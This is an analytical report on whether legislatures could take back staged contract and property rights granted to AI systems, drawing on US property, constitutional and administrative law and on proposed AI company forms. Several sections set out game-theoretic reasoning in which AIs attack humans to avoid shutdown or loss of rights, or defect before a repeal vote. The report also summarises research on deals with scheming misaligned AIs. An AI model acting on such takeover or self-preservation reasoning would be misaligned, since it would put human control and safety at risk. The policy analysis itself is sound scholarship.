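# Revocable licences or vested property rights: can early AI entitlements be taken back?

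## The legal terms and the AI entitlements they apply to

Some legal scholars and AI safety writers propose that the law should let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make contracts, own property and go to court in their own names. Each of these would be an entitlement, meaning anything the law lets a holder do, keep or claim. A legislature could make a staged grant, giving a narrow entitlement first and wider ones later, with the option to stop or go back at every step. Much of the appeal of staging comes from that option. If a legislature cannot withdraw an early stage, or can do so only at a price it will never agree to pay, the first step commits it to much more than it appears to.

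People who disagree about AI rights share the worry that early grants could be hard to reverse. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) for giving AIs contract and property rights early, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. But the best argument they can find against doing so is that it might create a point of no return. Hoel and Aguirre, a neuroscientist and a physicist, oppose such rights in *The Rights Monster* (2026) and call almost any of them a slippery slope towards the disempowerment of humans. How hard it would be to take such rights back depends largely on law much older than AI. In the United States, that law developed around building permits, welfare benefits and, in one case, confiscated raisins.

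### What AI systems can own and sign today

At present an AI system is somebody's property, owns nothing and cannot make a binding contract in its own name. As a result, Salib and Goldstein explain, a person who makes a bargain with an AI can refuse to perform without penalty, and the AI's owner can take whatever the bargain brings in and forbid any bargain that does not benefit the owner. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) reviewed tort cases, copyright cases and AI safety laws and found that the law consistently treats current systems as objects, which hold neither rights nor duties. Firms use AI agents to buy and sell, but the firm is the party to the resulting contract.

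An ownerless AI could not get around the problem by founding a company. Existing rules require legal persons to oversee a corporation's management, according to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), and a limited liability company without members has uncertain standing after a 90-day grace period. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the A-corp, a company form that humans would own and AI agents would run.

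Several states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and criticises their laws for lacking a sunset clause, which would end a law on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. Tennessee's governor signed a similar exclusion in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). The lack of a sunset clause is a fair criticism up to a point, but these bans are legally easy to undo. No AI system holds anything under them, so a legislature could repeal one in its next session without owing anyone a hearing or compensation. A state that has granted an entitlement may not be as free to take it back.

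Nothing in the nature of legal personality prevents a grant either. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) finds little question that a state could confer some kind of personality on AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) leaves open whether a state should do so.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the power to make enforceable contracts, the right to own property, including money, and the right to sue for wrongs such as deliberate damage. They consider the power to contract central and the other two rights as support for it. An AI that could make contracts but not own property would lose its earnings to the first person who took them. If anyone could lawfully destroy an AI, people would threaten it instead of offering it a deal.

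The reason for a grant affects how easily a state can end it. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, from natural persons. A legislature creates fictional persons for its own convenience and can dissolve them, but it only recognises natural persons and cannot cancel their basic rights. On this view, an AI entitlement based on usefulness is revocable in principle, while one based on what the AI is would not be. The distinction is only partly helpful, because the power to dissolve a holder does not include the power to keep its property. When a state dissolves a company, the money in the company's bank account goes to creditors and then to shareholders.

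### Licences, and when they stop being revocable

In property law, a licence is a permission to do something on another person's land that would otherwise be trespass. The owner may end it at any moment, and a dinner guest who then stays on becomes a trespasser. In *Marrone v. Washington Jockey Club* (1913), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to a man whom a racecourse had turned away after he bought a ticket. Justice Holmes wrote that the ticket made a contract but created no interest in the land, so Marrone could sue for breach of contract but could not insist on going in. A revocable licence is thus a permission that the grantor may end, normally without paying, but a grantor who has also promised to leave it in place may have to pay damages for revoking it.

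Sometimes the owner loses the power to revoke a licence, as when the licence is coupled with an interest. For example, someone who buys standing timber on a neighbour's land has a licence to enter and fetch it. The neighbour cannot cancel that licence while the timber is still there, because doing so would in effect confiscate the timber.

The other case arises when the holder has spent money in reliance on the permission. In *Holbrook v. Taylor* (1976), Kentucky's highest court held that a couple could not close a road across their land because their neighbours, who had permission to use it, had built a $25,000 house that depended on it. Not every state agrees. Rhode Island's supreme court rejected this approach in *Henry v. Dalton* (1959) because it would burden land with a permanent interest that nobody had put in a deed.

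These are rules between neighbours, and they apply to governments only by analogy. Courts are much slower to hold a state to the informal conduct of its officials than to hold a landowner to an informal agreement. But the two exceptions do show that a revocable permission is harder to withdraw when the holder has acquired something that is worthless without the permission, or has spent money expecting it to last.

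### Vested rights as immunities

Lawyers use the word "right" for several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld set out to separate in a 1913 article. In his scheme, a person has a claim when someone else owes them a duty. They have a privilege to do something when they have no duty not to do it. A power is the ability to change legal relations, as a person does by signing a contract or making a will. An immunity is freedom from someone else's power, so if A has an immunity against B, B cannot change A's legal position.

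Hohfeld's terms make the difference between a licence and a vested right quite precise. A licence holder has a privilege, which the grantor has the power to end. A vested right is one that a later change of law cannot remove without legal consequence, so its holder has gained an immunity and the grantor has lost a power. The right to make contracts is slightly different because it is itself a power. An AI that "contracts" today commits no offence, but its act binds no one. A legislature that gave AIs contractual capacity would be conferring a power, and the question of reversibility is whether AIs later acquire an immunity that protects the power itself or what they have gained by using it.

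In the standard American example, a city issues a builder a permit for an apartment block, and the council then changes the zoning to forbid apartments. If the builder has done nothing yet, the new rule applies and the permit gives her little protection. If she holds a valid permit and has, in good faith, done substantial work or spent substantial sums in reliance on it, most states treat her right to build as vested and let her finish.

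Wrongly revoking a permit can cost a government millions, as in the New York case *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996). A developer had spent more than $4 million on an industrial project when the town revoked its permit under pressure from residents. The state's highest court upheld the reinstatement of the permit and an award of more than $5 million in damages.

Spending alone does not create a vested right. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a California developer had spent over $2 million on grading, storm drains and other site works before a new coastal law took effect, but it had no building permit, and the state's supreme court held that nothing had vested. In a few states the right vests earlier. In Washington, a complete application is enough. Whenever the right vests, the immunity covers the building under way and does not extend to a second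 permit. It is also rarely absolute, since a city can usually still condemn the site and pay for it.

### Procedure, reasons and money

A person who loses an entitlement may have a claim to a fair procedure, to a reasoned decision or to compensation. These claims come from different bodies of law, and winning one does not mean winning the others.

Due process governs procedure. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government from depriving a person of property without due process of law. Since *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court has counted as property any benefit to which existing rules give a person a legitimate claim, as well as land and goods. Roth, a university teacher on a one-year contract, had no such claim to a second year.

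The holder's protection therefore depends largely on how the entitlement is drafted. A permit that officials may cancel for any reason gives its holder little protection. If they may cancel it only for cause, the holder has a property interest, and a court decides how much of a hearing the holder should get by weighing the private interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government, the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Supreme Court held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) that a legislature cannot avoid this requirement by writing a weaker procedure into the statute that creates the benefit.

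These procedural protections guard against mistakes about individuals. When Congress reduced food stamps for whole classes of recipients, the Court held in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) that the legislative process gave them all the process they were due. Ending an AI entitlement for every holder at once would therefore raise fewer procedural problems than removing one agent from a register.

A further difficulty is that both clauses protect a "person". Courts long ago extended the word to corporations, but no court has had to decide whether it covers an AI agent that a statute allows to make contracts. Salib and Goldstein think that a power to enforce contracts would mean little without due process, at least in contract, tort and property suits.

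Administrative law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies act, a court sets aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or capricious. An agency that reverses a policy has to weigh reliance interests, meaning what people stand to lose because they invested or planned expecting the rule to last.

The leading case is *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), on the programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The memorandum that created the programme stated that it conferred no substantive right, and participants received protection for only two years at a time. The Court accepted that these facts were relevant to how strong participants' reliance was, but held that the department still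 had to consider that reliance before ending the programme, and sent the decision back. The department remained free to end the programme later with better reasons, and nobody received compensation. The duty to consider reliance applies only to agencies, so a legislature can repeal its own statute without doing so.

Money comes from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the taking of private property for public use without just compensation. A regulatory taking is a regulation that burdens property so heavily that the clause applies even though the owner keeps title. *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) supplies the usual test. New York had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of it, and the Court weighed three factors:

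- the economic impact of the regulation on the owner;
- how far it interfered with distinct investment-backed expectations;
- the character of the government's action, in particular whether it resembled a physical invasion or a general adjustment of burdens for the common good.

The owners lost because they could still run the station at a reasonable return, as they had for decades, and could transfer some of the unused building rights to other sites nearby. Most claimants who rely on *Penn Central* also lose, since a large fall in value is rarely enough by itself.

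In some categories the government must pay compensation without any weighing of factors. One is the permanent occupation of property, however trivial. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) the occupation was cable equipment on the roof of an apartment building, for which New York had set a standard landlord fee of one dollar. The government must also pay when it takes goods outright, as in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where a federal scheme made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to support prices. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it must pay when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already barred that use.

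The *Lucas* rule probably would not help an AI much. Justice Scalia wrote that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, ought to expect that new regulation might make their property worthless, and an AI's assets would mostly be money, computing equipment and contract claims. *Horne* would help more, since it protects personal property against seizure.

### A model scheme in three stages

Suppose a state enacts a statute that grants entitlements to registered AI agents in three stages. In stage 1, they may make enforceable contracts worth up to $10,000 each. In stage 2, they may also hold assets of up to $1 million. Stage 3 removes the asset cap. Every stage is subject to a reserved power, a clause that preserves the state's right to amend or repeal what it grants. Because a stage 1 agent can be owed money but cannot hold assets, the statute would also have to name a custodian to receive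 its payments.

Delaware has drafted a similar proposal, although the holder would be a company. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI agent would manage and a single human or corporate member would keep funded. The company could hold property and sue. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, expects legislators to introduce the bill in 2027.

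The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would limit the programme to 30 months and each test to 24. Before dealing with any counterparty (a person or firm that contracts with, lends to or buys from the holder), the company would have to disclose that the test is temporary and when it is expected to end. Such a warning weakens later claims of reliance.

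Officials could revoke a participant's place on reasonable grounds, including conduct "contrary to public policy". The participant could appeal to a committee, but the draft rules out judicial review under the state's own administrative procedure act. That would remove the state-law requirement that officials give reasons. A participant could still bring a federal due process claim, but the broad grounds for revocation would make it harder to show a property interest in staying. Revocation would not cancel existing commitments to customers, since the draft requires a participant whose test period has ended to fulfil its ongoing duties to them or find someone else who will.

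That last provision separates future capacity from accumulated holdings, and most of the legal analysis depends on this distinction. Future capacity is the power to make new contracts or acquire new assets. Accumulated holdings are the assets and contract claims the holder acquired while the entitlement was in force. Suppose a stage 2 agent has $350,000 in the bank, servers worth $250,000 and a customer who owes it $9,000. If the legislature bars new contracts and acquisitions from 1 January, the agent loses future capacity, and its position is like that of the builder who wants a second permit. If the state empties the account, the agent's position is much closer to that of the raisin growers. The customer and the suppliers also have interests, and because they are human beings or companies, doubts about the legal status of AI do not weaken their claims.

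However, an agent's property rights cannot be neatly separated from its power to contract. An agent that loses all power to contract keeps its property but can do almost nothing with it. It cannot sell its servers, pay for electricity or hire a lawyer to collect the $9,000. The power to sell existing property resembles the timber buyer's licence to enter, and a court might well want to preserve it for a winding-up period even if every other power ended at once.

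Going back from stage 3 to stage 2 is harder still. An agent with $5 million would have to give up $4 million, and the statute would have to name someone to receive it. Under Delaware's draft, that could be the company's member, who has a right to distributions of its assets. If an agent owns property on its own, no one has that right.

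## The proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein see contract and property rights for AIs as a way to reduce the risk of violent conflict. On their argument, the rights do this only while AIs expect to keep them, so a legislature that stresses how easily it can withdraw the rights may weaken its own reason for granting them.

The proposal covers future systems that are about as capable as humans, can plan ahead and have goals that partly conflict with human goals. The systems need not be conscious, as long as they respond to incentives, as companies do. The proposal excludes systems so weak that people can always control them and systems so strong that nothing people do could hurt them.

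### The game without rights

Salib and Goldstein describe the present legal position as a game between two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack or hold back. Humans attack by shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and an AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

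| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, receiving 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back and 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the assumption that striking first gives a large advantage. Threats of punishment do not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

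One remedy would be to give AIs basic negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted. Owners could still make an AI work for them all the time, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. In the model, this raises the payoff to an AI that obeys while humans exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so there is peace.

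This peace no longer holds if a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans still need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Together they need more than 4,000, so no division of 3,999 satisfies both.

The more serious problem is that humans cannot credibly commit to such rights. A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe it because breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Any protection the AI gains leaves humans worse off, so they would benefit from removing it. An AI that expects them to do so knows that the game will end with the payoffs in the first table, where attacking is the better move. It then does best to attack sooner, and so do humans, who can work this out too. If humans also expect AIs to grow stronger, they have a further reason to attack while they can still win.

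### Why trade is supposed to make the rights last

Contract rights change each side's incentives because both gain from them. In Salib and Goldstein's example of an ordinary sale, buyer and seller each get a payoff of 1 if they don't trade and 3 if both perform. Without courts, a cheat gets 5 and the victim 0, so nobody trades. If courts make the cheat pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both sides perform.

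Each round of trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001. Humans who withdrew the AI's rights would lose their own gains from this trade, so the authors think a promise to respect contracts is credible, unlike a promise not to delete the AI. They do not think a contract not to attack each other would work, because a successful attacker would leave no court in which to sue. They instead put their hope in many small contracts, each of which a court can enforce.

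Some evidence from human affairs points the same way. They cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are useful, but they concern people who would go on living next to each other regardless of the law, and no government was offering one side the right to trade while reserving a power to cancel it.

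Even with trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome. If an AI believes that humans are about to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. The outcome therefore depends largely on what each side expects, which is why Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights early. Humans who let a weak AI keep part of what it earns, when they could take everything, give up something to signal that they mean to cooperate. By the same logic, taking the rights back from weak systems would signal the opposite, and stronger systems built later could read about it.

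### What a risk of withdrawal does to the numbers

The proposal assumes that trade can continue without a fixed end. Under a staged grant, the state keeps the option to end the trade. The calculation below, which is original to this report, adds that option.

Suppose the state withdraws the rights with probability *h* after each round. Trade then lasts 1/*h* rounds on average, and the AI can expect to earn 3/*h*. If it gets nothing after withdrawal, trade is worth more than an attack only when 3/*h* is above 5,000, so *h* must be below 0.06% a round. If withdrawal leads to open conflict, the AI still gets 1,000 at the end, and the limit rises to 0.075%. In general, if the AI gets *c* after withdrawal, the limit is 3/(5,000 − *c*).

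| What follows withdrawal | Payoff to the AI | Highest risk per round at which trade beats attack | Average rounds before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.06% | 1,667 |
| Both sides attack | 1,000 | 0.075% | 1,333 |
| Both sides leave each other alone | 3,000 | 0.15% | 667 |

How the state withdraws the rights therefore matters. An AI that expects the state only to end trade can tolerate two and a half times as much risk as one that expects to lose everything.

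How strict the 0.06% limit is depends on the length of a round, which the model does not specify. If a round is a day, the limit is about a 20% chance of withdrawal each year, and many laws are safer than that. If it is a week, the limit is about 3% a year. If it is a year, the rights would have to last 1,667 years on average. An agent that closes dozens of contracts a day could therefore tolerate far more political risk than one that sells a single vaccine formula every few years.

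The gain from each round matters just as much. If it fell from 3 to 1, the limit would fall from 0.06% to 0.02%. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing left to sell. They think comparative advantage could delay this for a long time. An AI that is better than people at everything may still hire people to maintain its servers, if doing the work itself would use computer chips it needs for something more valuable. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also need to stay alive, it would rather keep the energy than hire them.

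The model leaves out several things that make withdrawal more dangerous than the table suggests. One is discounting, which means valuing a gain less the later it comes. If the discount is very small, cooperation only needs more rounds to win. The authors say this is true in general, but it fails for larger discounts. An AI that valued each round 0.1% less than the one before would never value the whole future of trade above 3,000, however long it lasted. Discounting and the risk of withdrawal also add up, so their sum must stay below the limit.

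In the table, withdrawal also comes as a surprise. Legislatures, however, debate bills in public, often for months, and an AI could follow the debate. Once it thought the chance of repeal was one half, it would expect to gain very little from trade, and a strong enough AI would have a reason to defect before the vote. A known expiry date gives it a similar reason to defect shortly before that date.

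In the paper's model, an attacker's payoff is its total for the whole game. An AI that attacks in round 2,000 ends up with 5,000 and loses the 6,000 it has already earned, so attacking becomes less attractive with every round. This makes sense if the AI keeps its earnings in a bank account that would not survive a war. If it has already spent them on its goals, it can't lose them by attacking, and the choice between attack and trade is the same in round 2,000 as in round 1.

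None of this applies directly to a stage 1 agent in the model statute, because a system limited to $10,000 contracts and unable to mount an attack could not gain the 5,000 payoff. Salib and Goldstein expect rights for weak systems to make little difference to the danger either way. The limits matter for capable systems with large holdings, whose rights would also be the hardest to withdraw legally.

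### Whether humans could simply change the law again

One objection is that humans could repeal AIs' contract and property rights like any other law, and voters would have a strong motive to do so if AIs became very rich. Salib and Goldstein consider a version in which a future government taxes AIs so heavily that their rights become worthless. They answer that foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote already face this risk, but few governments tax them to ruin, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them.

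The comparison is only partly reassuring. Foreign companies can leave, and their home governments can retaliate. They also have constitutional protection in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that a Russian company was entitled to compensation for shipbuilding contracts the government had requisitioned. No court has extended this protection to an AI. Governments also sometimes seize foreign property despite the consequences, as Mexico did with foreign oil companies in 1938.

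The game also limits humans to attacking or continuing to trade. A real legislature could take a third of all AI wealth in a single year and then carry on trading, or it could stop new contracts and honour old ones. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, an economic case for AI rights by the same authors, recommends taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them. States normally do this, but an AI would have to guess where ordinary taxation stops and confiscation begins.

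They give a different answer to people who worry that the rights would be too hard to withdraw. They argue that humans would probably want to withdraw the rights only after AIs had done something very frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power. People would then unite, and AI rights would not stop them. They also argue that overriding these rights would be less morally serious than overriding human rights, because the purpose of AI rights was to keep humans safe.

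This is compatible with the need for credibility, up to a point. If humans would withdraw the rights only after an attack, the prospect of withdrawal is one more reason not to attack. But Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. With many AIs, a well-behaved one could lose its rights because of what another did, and its own good conduct would not lower *h*. Limiting withdrawal to the aftermath of an attack also doesn't address the case in which nothing terrible happens, but AIs own more each year and a majority of voters comes to regret the grant. Salib and Goldstein's A-corp design has revocable credentials, which would let humans deal with one company at a time.

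### Property as a stake in the legal system

In *The case for AI property rights*, the writer Guive Assadi makes a similar proposal for a different reason. He argues that AIs which own property would come to depend on the system that protects it. If a group of AIs robbed all humans, every AI would have to wonder whether it might be next, and people and AIs alike would stop investing. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to expropriate it and would easily win a war, but he thinks they don't, mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops, and the economy collapsed.

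Assadi notes two ways his argument differs from Salib and Goldstein's. It does not depend on human labour staying valuable, because robbing people who live entirely off their investments would still damage confidence in property. He also thinks the rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what their makers intend. A company whose AIs owned their wages could recover its training costs only if the AIs wanted to repay them.

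He accepts that the argument fails if a single AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else, since it would have no one to trade with or fear. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%, a personal estimate based on data he calls very noisy. The argument could also fail if AIs learned to coordinate well enough to agree to rob humans and spare one another.

It is doubtful that revocable property would give AIs the same reason to respect human property. An owner who may lose everything at the next election still has something to lose today, but Assadi's argument also requires AIs to see human property and their own as protected by the same rule, so that breaking it for humans endangers them too. If the law makes human property secure and AI property revocable, there are already two rules. An AI that helped to abolish human property would then be giving up less,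 and a rule protecting only AIs, which Assadi lists among the alternatives they might settle on, would seem less strange.

An AI has a better incentive to behave if it can lose its property for fraud or violence than if it can never lose it, and Salib and Goldstein also want continued recognition of AI contracts and property to depend on conduct. The AI has no such incentive if its property can be taken whenever the state changes its mind. As a warning against such takings, Assadi writes that when the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and removed them from their land in the 1830s, other tribes found it much harder to take its offers seriously, and this made later wars worse.

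The two arguments also depend on different parts of the entitlement. Salib and Goldstein's AI holds back because of the contracts it still expects to make, while Assadi's holds back because of what it already owns. If a state took the legally safer course of stopping all new AI contracts and leaving existing assets alone, Assadi's argument would survive in part, but Salib and Goldstein's game would lose the future gains it depends on.

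### How a state can bind itself

A legislature usually cannot stop a later one from changing the law, but it can promise to pay if the law changes. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the collapse of American savings and loan associations (thrifts).

About 435 thrifts failed between 1981 and 1983. By 1985 the federal fund that insured their deposits had $4.55 billion, and regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion. They instead asked healthy thrifts and investors to take over failing ones. To attract buyers for thrifts that owed more than they owned, the regulators offered an accounting concession. If a failing thrift had $100 million in assets and $130 million in deposits, the buyer could record the $30 million shortfall as an asset called supervisory goodwill and count it towards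 the capital that regulators required it to hold.

In 1989 Congress passed a law that forbade this. Regulators seized and liquidated two of the three thrifts that later sued, and the third, Glendale, survived by raising private money. Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice Souter's opinion accepted that the regulators could not bind Congress, but held that they could promise to cover the thrifts' losses if Congress changed the rules. He reasoned that if such promises could not be enforced, the government would lose "credibility at the bargaining table" and pay more for every contract it made. The government also could not avoid liability by passing a statute that declared its own contracts unenforceable.

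The Court thought that foreseeable change made the thrifts' case stronger, although it usually weakens a reliance claim. Capital rules had changed three times in 1982 alone, and the Court reasoned that the only sensible reason to put the accounting treatment in a contract was to decide who would bear the risk of another change. Souter wrote that it would have been "madness" to do these deals without that protection. A warning that an AI programme is temporary would therefore do little to weaken an express promise to pay if the programme ended early.

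Later rulings extended the principle. Judge Newman's opinion in *First Nationwide Bank v. United States* (2005) records that the trial court had treated even a 1993 change in tax law as a breach of a savings and loan contract. In another such case, the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals of these claims, upheld liability and damages, but only up to the amount available under the original contract. Glendale was still in litigation in the 2000s and eventually won about $381 million.

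A state could copy this by signing an agreement with each registered AI, or with a custodian acting for it, that promised a set payment if the legislature ended the programme within, say, ten years. The promise would have to be explicit, because a statute that merely grants a benefit does not normally count as a contract. The officials who signed would also need clear authority, as the thrift regulators had. The Constitution's Contract Clause, which forbids states to impair contracts, adds some protection. The Supreme Court used it in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977) to strike down the repeal of a promise to bondholders. But a state cannot bargain away its basic power to protect the public, so in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Court let Mississippi ban a lottery that it had chartered shortly before.

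This kind of promise has some weaknesses for an AI. A system that has lost the right to own money or sue for it cannot use the payment unless a human or a company can collect it. Payment may also come years too late, as it did for the thrifts that regulators had already closed. In the game, a promised payment raises *c*, the amount the AI is left with after withdrawal. That helps, but no likely award would come close to 5,000, which represents control of everything that survives a war.

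The promise would also affect humans. Members of Congress knew in 1989 that they were breaking agreements, and one called them bad deals, yet the law passed. Damages made withdrawal expensive without preventing it, which is perhaps what a legislature should want from a staged grant. But a promise large enough to impress an AI might also deter a later legislature from a withdrawal it ought to make. The Court admitted that such agreements may deter needed regulation by raising its cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the broader point that the ability to make credible commitments can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high, or help someone extort others.

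### Promises that need no change in the law

Since 2025, several AI safety researchers have looked for ways to make credible promises to AIs that have no legal rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. The best candidates are systems that are already working against their makers but are too weak to have much chance of taking over, because they may have no better option. The difficulty is convincing them that they will be paid.

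Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests using people as go-betweens, a scheme Nardo credits to the law professor Gabriel Weil. The AI names several people it trusts, preferably in different countries. Each can hold an ordinary contract that courts already enforce, and each makes the AI a legally unenforceable promise to use the proceeds as agreed. The AI has to trust the people it chose, but it does not have to trust its developer or depend on how courts will treat AI claims.

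This arrangement would be harder for a legislature to withdraw than a statutory right, because the contracts belong to humans. Repealing AI personhood would not affect them, and cancelling them would immediately raise issues under the Contract Clause or the Takings Clause. A state that chose not to grant AIs any rights, to keep its options open, might find that people had already created something similar by private agreement.

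An AI also has little reason to believe an offer, even a real one, because developers control what it remembers and what information it receives, and they often give it false information in tests. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses policies for limiting such deception, and adds that a moral reason to keep promises to AIs could make those promises more believable. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes rules that would let a model recognise when a company is making an honest offer.

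A state would face the same difficulty, because an AI cannot respond to a statute, or to a promise of compensation, if it suspects that the statute is part of a test.

Other researchers study promises made by AI systems rather than to them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that legal duties alone would not give an AI agent a reason to keep a contract, and relies on a proof-checking program to make the agent's commitments enforceable. Such a program could still work after the repeal of any statute, but it binds only the agent and would not stop a government from changing its mind.

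*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* deals with human unreliability more simply, by favouring deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that nobody has to rely on a long-term promise. Stage 1 of the model statute could apply this by allowing only contracts that finish within 30 days. The state could then end the programme within a month by refusing new contracts and letting existing ones run out.

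## Corporate charters and companies run by AI

A legislature could let AI systems trade through companies, without inventing a new kind of legal person. A company can already own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Because it exists only with a state's permission, company status looks like the easiest entitlement to take back. In cases since 1819, American courts have generally let states end companies but have rarely let a state keep what a company owned.

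### The A-corp

AI agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear, so after an accident nobody may know which agent caused it or who was behind that agent. *How to Count AIs* proposes to solve this problem with the A-corp, a type of company that Arbel, a law professor, designed with Goldstein and Salib. AI agents make its decisions, and its human owners appear on a public register. The owners risk only what they have invested, as in an ordinary company, unless they abuse the company form.

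Each A-corp has a secure digital key, which its owners give to an AI manager. An act binds the company only if it carries a valid signature. The manager can issue weaker credentials to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. The public register could hold similar limits, for example a $10,000 cap on what an agent can commit the company to, or a date when its authority ends. A payment outside those limits would fail, like a card payment over the credit limit.

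*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three authors, describes "revocable credentials" as part of a leash on AI. If the state could cancel a company's key, the company could not sign new contracts or move the money it already had. A regulator could freeze an A-corp within seconds without changing who owned anything. But the company's suppliers would also stop getting paid, so the statute would have to authorise someone else, such as a receiver, to pay them. Legislators would also have to decide who may cancel a key and on what grounds. If they required misconduct, the company would probably be entitled to a hearing, like the holder of a permit that officials may cancel only for cause.

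More simply, the owners could pay themselves all the company's assets as a dividend and wind it up. The paper acknowledges this, but suggests that the owners of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let the AIs spend some of its money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. An AI whose spending depends on the owners' preference has little of the security that the trade argument for AI rights requires.

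An A-corp is easy to take back from the AI, which never owned anything, but harder to take back from its owners. Because they are human, the Constitution clearly protects their property, and they can vote and lobby against repeal.

Under the A-corp proposal, the law would also eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for public-facing transactions. Businesses that failed to check an agent's credentials could share liability for the harm it did. This would make the register much more useful to victims, but it would also make A-corps harder to abolish, because every firm that uses AI agents would have to go through one. Unless a legislature had a replacement ready, abolishing A-corps would disrupt all of those firms.

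Under a different design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an agent's authority lapses when its credential expires. If officials do nothing, the entitlement therefore ends, whereas an A-corp's key stays in force. Expiry also weakens any claim to a further term, as it did for Roth, the teacher on a one-year contract.

Routine renewal can undo much of this. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), decided the same day as *Roth*, the teacher had also been on one-year contracts, but he had worked in the Texas state college system for ten years. The Supreme Court gave him the chance to prove that the college had an unwritten understanding amounting to tenure. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity also does not expire while the agency is considering a renewal application that the holder made in time. If a federal agency issued an AI agent's credentials,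 a delay in deciding on renewal could unintentionally let the agent keep operating past the end of its term.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina has gone further than any American state towards companies without human managers. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to rewrite the country's 1972 companies law. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, the bill would let partners set most of a company's rules and would add legal forms for the digital economy and AI.

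One of these forms is the automated company. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that article 14 requires such a company to declare its automation in its charter and carry the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for harm that its AI agents cause. Arbel and his co-authors approve of that rule but doubt that victims could use it, because the bill has no register of keys or disclosure of owners to help them find the right company. The legal newspaper Diario Judicial (2026) considers the most delicate question to be how to attribute intention and responsibility, and how to prove anything, when a business no longer has human operators.

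The bill has special rules on dissolution for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run according to computer code on a shared digital ledger. Article 265 covers three events:

- the main program can never run again;
- the members permanently lose access to it through no fault of their own;
- someone changes it so that it no longer identifies the members.

None of these would help a government that had simply changed its mind about DAOs. It would have to rely on ordinary company law or go back to Congress.

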